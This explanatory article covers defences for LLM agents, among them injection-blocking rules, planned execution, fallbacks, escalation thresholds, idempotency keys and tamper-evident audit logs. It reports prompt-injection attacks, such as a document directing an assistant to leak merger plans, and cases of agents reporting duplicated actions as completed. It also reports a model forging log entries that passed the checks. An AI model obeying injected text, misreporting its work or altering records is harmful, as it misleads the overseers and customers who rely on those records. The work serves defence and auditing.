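This rule blocks action `a` if the action sends something outside the company, has been influenced by untrusted text, and carries a secret. Influence passes through dependencies, so if an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on a supplier's document, the email counts as tainted.

The researchers tested the rule on GPT-4.1 mini with a document that told the assistant to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the assistant sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule, it never sent them, and it still completed the harmless task of emailing an internal report to a colleague all five times. That task shows little about false refusals, because the rule never applies to internal recipients.

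FORGE is likely to block harmless actions in ordinary use because it assumes that everything in the conversation influences the model's next output. Once the assistant has read a supplier's email and a confidential price list, the rule blocks any reply to the supplier, even a thank-you note.

A larger test on AgentDojo used other rules and GPT-4o. Without FORGE, 14.1% of attacks got through and the assistant completed 83.7% of the attack-free tasks. One set of rules refused every consequential call once untrusted text had entered the conversation, which cut those figures to 0.6% and 33.2%. Another set checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its recipient or target came from. With those rules, 0.9% of attacks got through and the assistant completed 62.5% of the tasks. Checking individual actions therefore let the assistant complete nearly twice as many tasks as refusing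 them all, with about the same security, though the completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE.

FORGE can also require one step before another and leave the rest of the order to the model. In a system that studies drug side effects, assistants needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US regulator's database. Enforcing this rule reduced unapproved reads from 40 in 15 trials to none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. The refusal message identified the missing approval, so the assistant could get it and try again. According to the researchers' summary, enforcement made each trial take about a fifth longer. This is much less disruptive than writing out the whole investigation in advance.

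### When the next step depends on what the assistant reads

When the steps are predictable, planning ahead can even help. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, which writes and tests a program before it visits a website. Across three models and 581 web tasks, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for an open-loop assistant that had the same tools and guidance plus a browser. In a separate security test, Baya followed none of the injected instructions, while the open-loop assistant began to follow 16.2% of them, though few of those attacks reached their goal.

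With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya's lead shrank to 2.4 points, and the open loop did better on the two shopping sites. Baya took 327 seconds per task instead of 87 and cost about twice as much. People also had to build a documented set of functions for each website beforehand. A seller can still use a misleading product page to get a counterfeit chosen, because the purchase is already part of the plan.

Some tasks can't be planned this way at all. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user asking an assistant to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. An earlier analysis they cite found no such tasks in their benchmark.

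Other benchmarks also favour fixed plans. According to *Trident*, only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data that the assistant reads during the task, while nearly all of ReplanInject's do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks that depend on such data.

A plan can include branches for expected results, such as ordering a different kettle if the first is out of stock. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) objects that nobody can list every possible error in advance, particularly in work like debugging. An attacker who controls a result may also be able to choose the branch. For example, if the bookkeeper's program pays invoices marked "final notice" at once and all others on Friday, a sender can get paid sooner by adding those words.

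In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most legitimate tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the program was fixed before the data arrived. Sometimes an assistant couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned nearby ones, and the program continued with the wrong data.

Writing a new plan after a failure recovers some of these tasks. Baya may rewrite its program up to three times, using error messages that must not contain any text from the website, since an attacker could otherwise reach the planner through them. Replanning works only if something reports a failure. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that also replans only after a failed step. The system solved 8 of 14 tasks with each of two GPT-5.6 models. In one unsolved task about customer complaints, the plan left out some data sources, but every step reported success, so the system never replanned.

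The remaining option is to ask the user. In Xu and colleagues' design, CapLite, code allows a change only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the change affects, such as the payee and the amount. Otherwise, it asks the user to confirm. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the unprotected assistant. Under attack, CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks, while the unprotected assistant completed 50.2%. Most of the gap came from small models planning badly, and the test counted every request for confirmation as a failure.

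The bookkeeper could answer such a request by comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices. This takes about a minute for each new account, and with a saved list of confirmed accounts, she wouldn't be asked about the same one again. The customer's refund needs less of her attention because its steps hardly vary and the shop can write them in code.

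## What the product does when the model fails

Even when the shop writes the refund steps in code, the model can fail at its part. The host program then switches to a fallback that the shop chose before launch. It selects the fallback using facts it can check, such as a timeout or a parsing error, so the same failure always leads to the same response.

### Triggers and responses

| Trigger | First response | If that doesn't help |
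|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't respond in time | Retry once | Menu |
| The output has an invalid format | Retry once, with the error message | Menu |
| The gate refuses the call | Fixed answer giving the reason | Person |
| The request is out of scope | Fixed answer saying where to go | Menu |
| Confidence is too low | Person | Fixed answer promising a reply by a set time |
| The model keeps failing | Menu, with no further calls to the model | Person, or a safe stop |

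A retry needs a limit, usually one or two attempts, and it helps only if something can change between attempts. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, used Llama 3 8B to sort support tickets, with a limit of 64 tokens per answer. With examples in the prompt, the model often reached the limit while still writing an opening remark, and 15.1% of its outputs didn't parse. A retry under the same conditions would probably have failed the same way. On a sample of 200 tickets, a stricter prompt and a limit of 128 tokens cut these failures from 18.5% to zero.

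A fixed answer is text written and approved in advance. It suits cases where the gate refuses a call, because the gate would refuse the same call again unless the model first obtained whatever was missing, such as the customer's confirmation.

A menu can do more than a fixed answer. The customer logs in, picks the order and the fault from lists, and uploads a photograph. Code then applies the refund rules without calling the model. If the menu doesn't cover the problem, the case goes to a person. In a safe stop, the product takes no further action, saves a list of anything unfinished and tells the customer when to expect a reply.

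Code can detect a timeout or a parsing error with certainty, but recognising that a request is out of scope usually takes a model or a trained classifier, and either can be wrong. Some messages should skip the usual order of fallbacks. If a patient mentions suicide, for example, the product should give a crisis response at once.

### When to hand a case to a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop $200 on average and a conversation with a member of staff costs $6. If the probability of error is $e$, answering automatically has an expected cost of $200e$, while handing over costs $6 every time. The shop should answer automatically only while

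$$e \times 200 < 6, \quad \text{or} \quad e < \frac{6}{200} = 3\%$$

It therefore needs to be more than 97% sure of the answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are accurate.

The threshold is higher when the possible loss is smaller. If the most the shop can lose on a kettle is $40, it can accept an error probability of up to 15%. A higher staff cost also raises the threshold. Gupta cites an industry average of $17.19 for a support call to a North American IT help desk. At that cost, the shop could accept an error probability of up to 8.6% on a $200 error.

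Staff make mistakes too. If they get 2% of cases wrong, handing over a case costs an average of $10 ($6 plus 2% of $200), and the threshold rises to 5%.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, "On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff". *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that a system should decline a case when the expected loss from deciding is at least the penalty for declining. Chow also described the trade-off between errors and declined cases. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), declining more cases lowers the error rate, but each further reduction requires declining more additional cases than the last.

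Gupta's results show the same pattern. A simple statistical classifier learned from 33,486 labelled tickets and sorted 9,567 new ones into eight queues. The penalty was 1 unit for handing a ticket to a person and 5 for sending it to the wrong queue, so the rule lets the classifier route a ticket only if the probability of error is at most 20%. The classifier gave each ticket a score between 0 and 1, and tickets below a set minimum went to a person.

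| Minimum score | Tickets sorted automatically | Accuracy on those | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Handing over the first 19% of tickets prevented about nine errors per 100 tickets. Raising the minimum from 0.80 to 0.90 handed over another 15% of tickets but prevented fewer than one additional error per 100.

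The cheapest minimum score was 0.60. It would have been 0.80 if the scores had been accurate probabilities, but the classifier's scores were too low. Tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right queue about 85% of the time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying Chow's rule directly to scores estimated from data, because they are inexact. The shop should instead try several minimum scores on past cases with known answers, pick the cheapest and confirm it on cases it has not used yet.

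### How well confidence scores predict errors

A language model can output a confidence score with an answer. Researchers often measure how useful these scores are by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores that carry no information have an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUROC of 1.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models on 100 trivia questions. However, rewording the request for confidence changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

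Stated confidence was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on professional work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (*READY or Not*, 2026) gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet's confidence was the better guide to which answers were right. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet's. The researchers assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, so no amount of review could have taken any system above 90%.

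The scores also tend to be too high. In Gupta's test, GPT-4o-mini reported a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket when it had examples to follow, but got only 45.9% of them right. A company can correct this by replacing each stated score with the share of past answers at that score that were right. The correction changed GPT-4o-mini's score from 1.000 to 0.480 on every ticket, which is close to its actual accuracy but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. After this correction, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person. The eighth sorted 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly. The models had seen only the names of the queues and at most 24 examples, so they might do better with proper definitions.

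The shop could instead let the model decide when to escalate, but models differ widely in the accuracy at which they choose to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than escalate when the stated accuracy reached about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it reached 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The correct decision follows from comparing two numbers, so the host program can make it without error once it has a good estimate of accuracy.

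#### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and trust an answer it gives repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Newer models that reason at length before answering may have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) warns that a model can produce the same wrong answer on every sample, in which case this check would miss the error.

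Agreement was also weaker than stated confidence in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, with an AUROC of 0.765 against 0.790. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both signals on two small models, using questions where some errors matter more than others. Stated confidence helped to pick out the answers worth giving, while agreement added little or made the choice worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite for a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and only agreement across five samples flagged its errors reliably. A company therefore has to test the signals on its own model and cases.

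#### Separate checkers

A checker can help if it has information the model lacks. When Gupta scored each ticket by how many of the eight combinations of model and prompt agreed on the queue, AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.77. Adding the prediction of the classifier, which was trained on thousands of real tickets, raised them to between 0.69 and 0.84. The order database is still the best checker for the shop's refunds.

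Detecting an error doesn't correct it. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a checker that repeated the question in different words and replaced answers that didn't hold up. On a small model its AUROC reached 0.990, but it made 4.32 times as many calls and changed no outcomes. Sethi gives a formula for the average gain in accuracy from replacing a flagged answer:

$$\text{gain} = e\,r - (1-e)\,h$$

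Here $e$ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, $r$ is the chance that a retry corrects a wrong answer, and $h$ is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. Suppose 60% of flagged answers are wrong, and a retry corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. The gain is 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, or 14 more right answers per 100 retries. But 46 of the 100 answers would be wrong, far above the shop's 3%, so flagged answers should go to a person.

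### Circuit breakers

If the model's server goes down and the host program waits 20 seconds for each attempt, one retry makes every customer wait 40 seconds for the menu. A circuit breaker avoids this by stopping calls after a run of failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the program counts failures. If there are too many within a set period, say five in a minute, the breaker opens.
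2. **Open.** The program makes no calls and uses the fallback immediately. After a set time, say two minutes, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** A few calls go through as a test. After a set number of successes in a row, the breaker closes. A single failure opens it again.

The shop should count timeouts, server errors and unparseable outputs. If it also counted refusals by the gate, an attacker could send a stream of forbidden requests and switch the assistant off for everyone. Instead, the shop can count refusals within each conversation and hand over any conversation with too many.

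A circuit breaker doesn't trip when a model responds promptly with wrong answers. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators open the breaker manually, so the shop's staff could stop the assistant when they notice wrong answers. Banks need broader plans for switching off agents.

### The Simplex architecture

A circuit breaker acts only after several calls have failed, which is too late for an aircraft. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, switches earlier. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller designed to guarantee safety, and a decision module that chooses between them.

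For example, a complex controller might fly a drone quickly between trees. The decision module measures the drone's position and speed, and must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still stop the drone safely. It can return control to the complex controller once the drone is stable. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the decision module, so engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates those conditions.

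In the shop, the model corresponds to the complex controller, the gate to the decision module and the menu to the simple controller. The analogy works for refunds because code can check the amount against the price paid before issuing a refund. It also works for GURU, whose fallbacks include validated algorithms for avoiding collisions.

A deterministic fallback fails for much of what the assistant says, because a conversation often has no measurable safe state. The host program cannot measure whether a customer is about to rely on a false promise of a 90-day return. If it switches to the menu afterwards, the customer has still read the promise. Doing nothing may not be safe either, for instance when a customer reports a stolen card. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar design to changes that agents propose to cloud systems. Its gate enforces the approval procedure exactly,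 but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

### Actions interrupted halfway

Suppose the host program sends the $40 kettle refund to the payment system and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the refund may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Sending the refund again could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer with nothing.

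Looking up the order before retrying prevents a duplicate payment when only the confirmation was lost. It may not when the original request is still on its way, because the lookup can't distinguish a delayed request from one that never arrived. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that, even with this check, any program that eventually retries a request that never arrived will also retry one that is delayed, and will pay twice if the original arrives late enough.

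Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. The six strongest repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the assistant reported that it had completed the task.

The remedy is for the host program to attach a unique request number, called an idempotency key, to the refund. The payment system carries out at most one request with that number and returns the first result if the number arrives again. The retry and the late original carry the same number, so the system pays only once. When Li's services accepted such numbers for every action that needed one, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

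The remaining duplicates came from assistants that sent the first request without a number or changed the number when they retried. There were no duplicates in the 432 late cases where an assistant reused the original number. The host program should therefore create the number itself and save it before sending anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the number from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. A retry just after the block ends would get a new number, so the shop would do better to store one number with each approved refund. The shop also needs to know how long the payment system keeps each number, because a later retry could pay the refund again. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours.

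Waiting is a poor substitute for request numbers unless the delay has a short, known limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of Li's runs, and a run took 50 minutes on average. When the host program attached request numbers, 94% of runs gave the right result, and a run took a minute and a half. If a payment system doesn't accept request numbers, the shop should stop safely and have a person find out what happened.

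A task with several steps can also stop between them. Suppose a customer exchanges the kettle for a more expensive model, and the assistant charges the difference before the warehouse reports that the new kettle is out of stock. The product then needs a compensating action, which reverses the effect of a completed step. Here it would refund the difference. The refund needs its own request number, since it can be interrupted too. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the assistant later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Some steps can't be reversed. Sending the confirmation email is one of them, so the shop should do it last.

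### How fallbacks fail

Fallbacks run rarely, so faults in them can go unnoticed for years. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage from around 2001. The website had started to show shipping speeds, which the web servers read from a cache, a store of recent copies. If the cache failed, the servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server queried the database at once, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped work because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

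Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, and asks why a company would keep its main method if the fallback is more reliable. The shop keeps the model because it handles more kinds of request than the menu, though the menu is more reliable. Amazon also advises running an essential fallback constantly, which does apply to the shop. The shop could offer the menu to all customers, or send one refund request in 50 through it, to find faults in the menu while the model is still working.

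Handing cases to staff fails when there are more cases than staff can handle. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and hands over 5%, it needs enough staff for 500. If a model outage sent every conversation to staff, they would have twenty times as many to handle. The shop should therefore use the menu during an outage and save refund requests that it can't process yet.

A long queue also raises the threshold for handing over. Lei and colleagues count each needless refusal against a limited budget for follow-up, so refusals weigh more heavily when the budget is tight. If a $6 conversation effectively costs $20 because other customers have to wait, the 3% threshold becomes 10%. The shop would then make more mistakes on its busiest days, so it may prefer to promise a reply the next morning.

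Even when a member of staff is free, the handover can lose what the customer has already explained. Staff need the order, the customer's request and photograph, each call that ran and its result, and the reference number of any unconfirmed refund. The host program should take these from its own records, because a summary written by the model could wrongly show the refund as completed, or as completed twice.

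A company may also keep a second model as a backup. This helps when the first supplier's servers are down, provided the backup doesn't run in the same data centre. It helps less with wrong answers, because models from different suppliers can share mistakes. In a small exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *GURU* describes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where identical copies of control software share faults and the established defence is to use different designs. If the prompt misstates the returns policy, a second model that reads the same prompt will probably repeat the mistake. The menu avoids the models' shared errors, but somebody still has to check its rules against the policy.

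## Audit logs and who writes them

An accountant at the shop finds a $180 refund from three weeks ago. To check it, she needs to know what the model requested, which rule applied, who approved the refund and whether the money went out. She should be able to find all of this in the audit log. The host program usually writes that log, so she also needs a way to check the log itself.

### What one entry contains

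Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action an assistant takes. The entry for this refund, on the coffee machine in order C512, might look like this, with the eight fields running from `intent` to `delegation`:

```
entry:       4127
time:        2026-11-12 10:42:17 UTC
intent:      issue_refund(order_id="C512", amount=180)
policy:      refund rules v14: over $100, refer to a person
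approval:    staff member 27, 10:42:09, shown "Refund $180 on C512"
execution:   refund $180 on C512, request number RF-88213
effects:     paid, payment reference P-60412
context:     order record 5be1, customer's photo c07a, live system
code:        host program 3.8.2, refund tool 1.4, model 2026-10-20
delegation:  none
previous:    7a1c
```

The intent is the call the model proposed, and the execution is the call that ran. They differ slightly here because the host program added a request number. The policy field records which version of the rules applied, since the shop may have changed its $100 limit since then. The effects field holds what the payment system returned. If the payment system never replied, the field must record that, whatever message the model sent the customer.

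The context field identifies the information the action was based on and shows whether the action happened on the live system or a test one. The code field identifies the versions of the software and, here, of the model. If another agent had asked for the refund, the delegation field would name that agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field carry a digital signature tying the approver to this action, because any program can write a staff number into a text field.

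Many existing logs contain much less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of recorded agent runs in which the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. With such a log, the accountant couldn't tell whether the approval came before the refund. The paper also proposes recording how many times the host program has used each approval, which would show if one approval had covered two refunds.

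If the host program writes its only entry after the refund, a crash halfway leaves no record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) avoids this with separate entries for the call and the response. After a crash, the program has to add an entry documenting the gap. *Agent Audit Trail* is an individual's work-in-progress draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

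Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an incident and looked for the safety check that had applied to a harmful command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search on the policy field returned just that one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so a real investigator, who may not know what to look for, would probably get worse results.

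### Why the log has to keep the model's output

The accountant can't reconstruct the model's decision by running the request again, because the same prompt can produce a different answer. The order database has also changed since the refund, and the supplier may have replaced the model. Even if a rerun produced the same $180 refund, she would learn little about what happened three weeks ago.

The host program therefore has to save the model's raw output when it arrives, along with the prompt that produced it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for their experiments in *Hearsay*. Their agents' runs vary, so they published the saved records, which other researchers can use to repeat the analysis.

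The prompt may differ from the full conversation because host programs often shorten long conversations to fit. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the shortened versions kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. If a customer said early on that she wanted a replacement and no refund, the shortened version may omit this. Saving both versions would show whether the model failed to follow her instruction or never received it.

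Engineers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between suppliers, it raises privacy concerns and a supplier's contract may forbid storing it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another IETF draft, includes it where available to help people review how the agent reached a decision.

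### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Suppose an employee wants to hide where some of the money went and changes the refund in entry 4127 from $180 to $80. In an ordinary file, nobody would notice. A hash chain exposes the change by means of fingerprints. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry in the chain contains the fingerprint of the one before:

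$$\text{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $e_{i-1}$ is the whole previous entry, including the fingerprint it contains. The table shows three entries with invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4126 | Looked up order C512 | 19d3 | 7a1c |
| 4127 | Refunded $180 | 7a1c | e4b9 |
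| 4128 | Told the customer that the refund was paid | e4b9 | 52f0 |

After the edit, the fingerprint of entry 4127 might be 3d07, but entry 4128 still contains e4b9. A program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the edit, the employee has to put 3d07 into entry 4128, which changes that entry's fingerprint, and then correct every later entry in the same way. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can do this for 10,000 entries in about a second with a short program.

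Editing the last entry is easier still, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed them at every position except the end of the log.

The fingerprint also depends on exactly how the program writes the entry. If one version of the software writes the amount as 180 and another as 180.0, the chain will seem broken even though nobody has altered anything. Both *Agent Flight Recorder* and Sharif's draft therefore prescribe a single way to order the fields and write the numbers.

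### Merkle trees and outside anchors

To stop anyone from rewriting the whole chain unnoticed, the shop can regularly give a recent fingerprint to somebody outside the company. Engineers call this anchoring. If the shop later changes an older entry, its chain will no longer match the fingerprint the outsider holds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor the log in batches of 100 entries. For each batch, the program builds a Merkle tree. It computes the fingerprint of every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair and continues until one is left, which is the root. For a batch of four entries with fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

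$$M = H\big(H(h_1 \parallel h_2) \parallel H(h_3 \parallel h_4)\big)$$

where $\parallel$ means joining two fingerprints end to end. To prove that the second entry belongs to this batch, the shop gives an auditor that entry, $h_1$ and $H(h_3 \parallel h_4)$. She computes $M$ from these and compares it with the anchored value. For a batch of 100 she needs only seven extra fingerprints, and the shop doesn't have to show her any other customer's entry.

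The program then links each batch to the one before:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

The shop anchors $R_t$, so deleting a whole batch would also break the sequence. With Merkle trees, the researchers detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, including those at the end of the log. Anchoring was necessary to detect a forked log, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of events and shows them to different people.

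The outsider can be a timestamping service, a public register or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built the blockchain version, accept that a hash chain on storage that allows no changes is enough for internal audits. They add that a register or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides in a possible dispute trust it. A blockchain is worth considering when the two sides have not agreed on an outsider to trust. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

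Recording and protecting an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 took much longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch. Most of these measurements used simulated work, but the shop would hardly notice even ten times the delay, since each call to the model takes seconds. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries a day would fill about 51 megabytes, though full prompts and photographs would take far more.

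Anchoring protects only log entries the shop has already anchored. If the shop logs one event per second and anchors entries in batches of 100, an intruder who takes over the host program can still alter up to the last 100 seconds of entries and write false ones from then on.

### A valid chain over a false log

Fingerprints show that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the program recorded every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters.

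In one audit, a language model read the source code of sixteen programs that run AI agents, looking for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the program itself. It found none. Three programs kept only a log that they wrote about their own work, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A model from another supplier repeated the audit and also found no independently checkable record. All sixteen programs are programming assistants with public source code, so commercial customer-service products may do better.

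The researchers then added a hash chain to one of the programs, aider, and made it write false logs while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement the model never made, that all the software tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 cases, because aider had computed correct fingerprints of false entries.

Logs also lose information without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research program, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the refusal. It also refuses replies in which a call has an argument it rejects, and leaves these out of the log too. In one set of tests, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. The missing calls never ran, but a shop's accountant would want to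 know if the model had tried to refund $400 before it refunded $40.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal gaps in a log. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs, made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented, and asked readers whether each log had been altered.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
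| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine logs. The models were much better at using a log to explain what had gone wrong, and named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

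### Comparing the log with an independent record

The researchers kept an independent record, written by a system that the agent and its host program don't control. Every message between the host program and the model passed through a separate logging program. Another recorder noted which programs ran, how they ended and which files changed. Code then compared this record with the host program's log, treating items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions or changes.

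For the main test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before they collected 84 new logs from agents running on GPT-5.5. They made 66 altered copies, and the comparison found the alteration in 64. In the 84 unaltered logs, it reported no inventions or changes. It reported omissions in 15, and these were real because SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

The comparison needs exceptions for harmless differences. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool result never goes back to the model, so the program that logs the messages never receives it. After the researchers extended the exceptions, one false alarm remained.

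The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false items to the log that would pass the comparison with the independent record. It failed with newly written text but succeeded all 35 times it reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. The researchers then let each item in the independent record account for only one item in the log, which stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The shop needs the same rule when it checks refunds, because otherwise one genuine payment could account for two entries.

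An independent record of the conversation alone isn't enough. In another experiment, the host program changed a failed software test to a pass before sending the result to the model, so the messages and the log contained the same false result. The other recorder had captured how the test program ended, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

All of these runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, but a shop is in some ways easier to check. Its payment company keeps a record of every refund, and the assistant can't alter that record. Suppose the log lists 212 refunds on Tuesday and the payment company's statement lists 213. The request numbers show which refund is missing from the log, and the shop can then check whether an employee made it by hand or the host program failed to record it. If a refund appears only in the log, the customer never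 received it.

Payment statements don't record promises. If a customer says the assistant offered a 90-day right of return, the shop needs a copy of the conversation held by someone else. The model's supplier may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the independent record exactly. The shop can also email each customer a transcript, which gives the customer a copy that the shop can't change.

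The shop still has to keep the assistant away from the records the shop controls. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the log where the agent cannot change it, since an agent that can edit files may edit its own log. Dai and colleagues also blocked every network connection except the one through their logging program, because actions taken over any other connection would appear in neither record.

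### Three verdicts on a claim

Companies often describe their controls in a sentence, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows what it would take to check that claim, using an invented firm whose AI assistant emails documents.

To check a claim that the assistant followed a policy, the firm has to specify, before anyone reads a log, the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The narrower claim is then that whenever the assistant emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved that recipient and that attachment. The assistant writes one log, an authorization server records the approvals, and the mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

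The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show at least one violation. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records cover every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

The assistant's settings can't be used to check the claim, because they show only what it could send. For one email, all three records list the same recipient and attachment, and the approval came three seconds before the email was sent. That email complied, but the others may not have.

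A second email went to a press address. The assistant's log shows that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorization server has no approval for the email. If the server's record is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The click doesn't count because the assistant's own software recorded it and the policy requires an approval from the server. Even an approval from the server wouldn't show that the person had read the request, and people who approve many requests often stop reading them.

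For a third email, the firm lost the server's record of that hour when it moved its files. No approval survives, but one may have existed, so the auditor can't report a violation. The auditor reports the firm's failure to keep the record as a separate finding.

The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the assistant's account, but the assistant's log lists three. The log's hash chain and signature are valid. The assistant may have sent the fourth email, or a person may have used the same account, and it takes another record to identify the sender.

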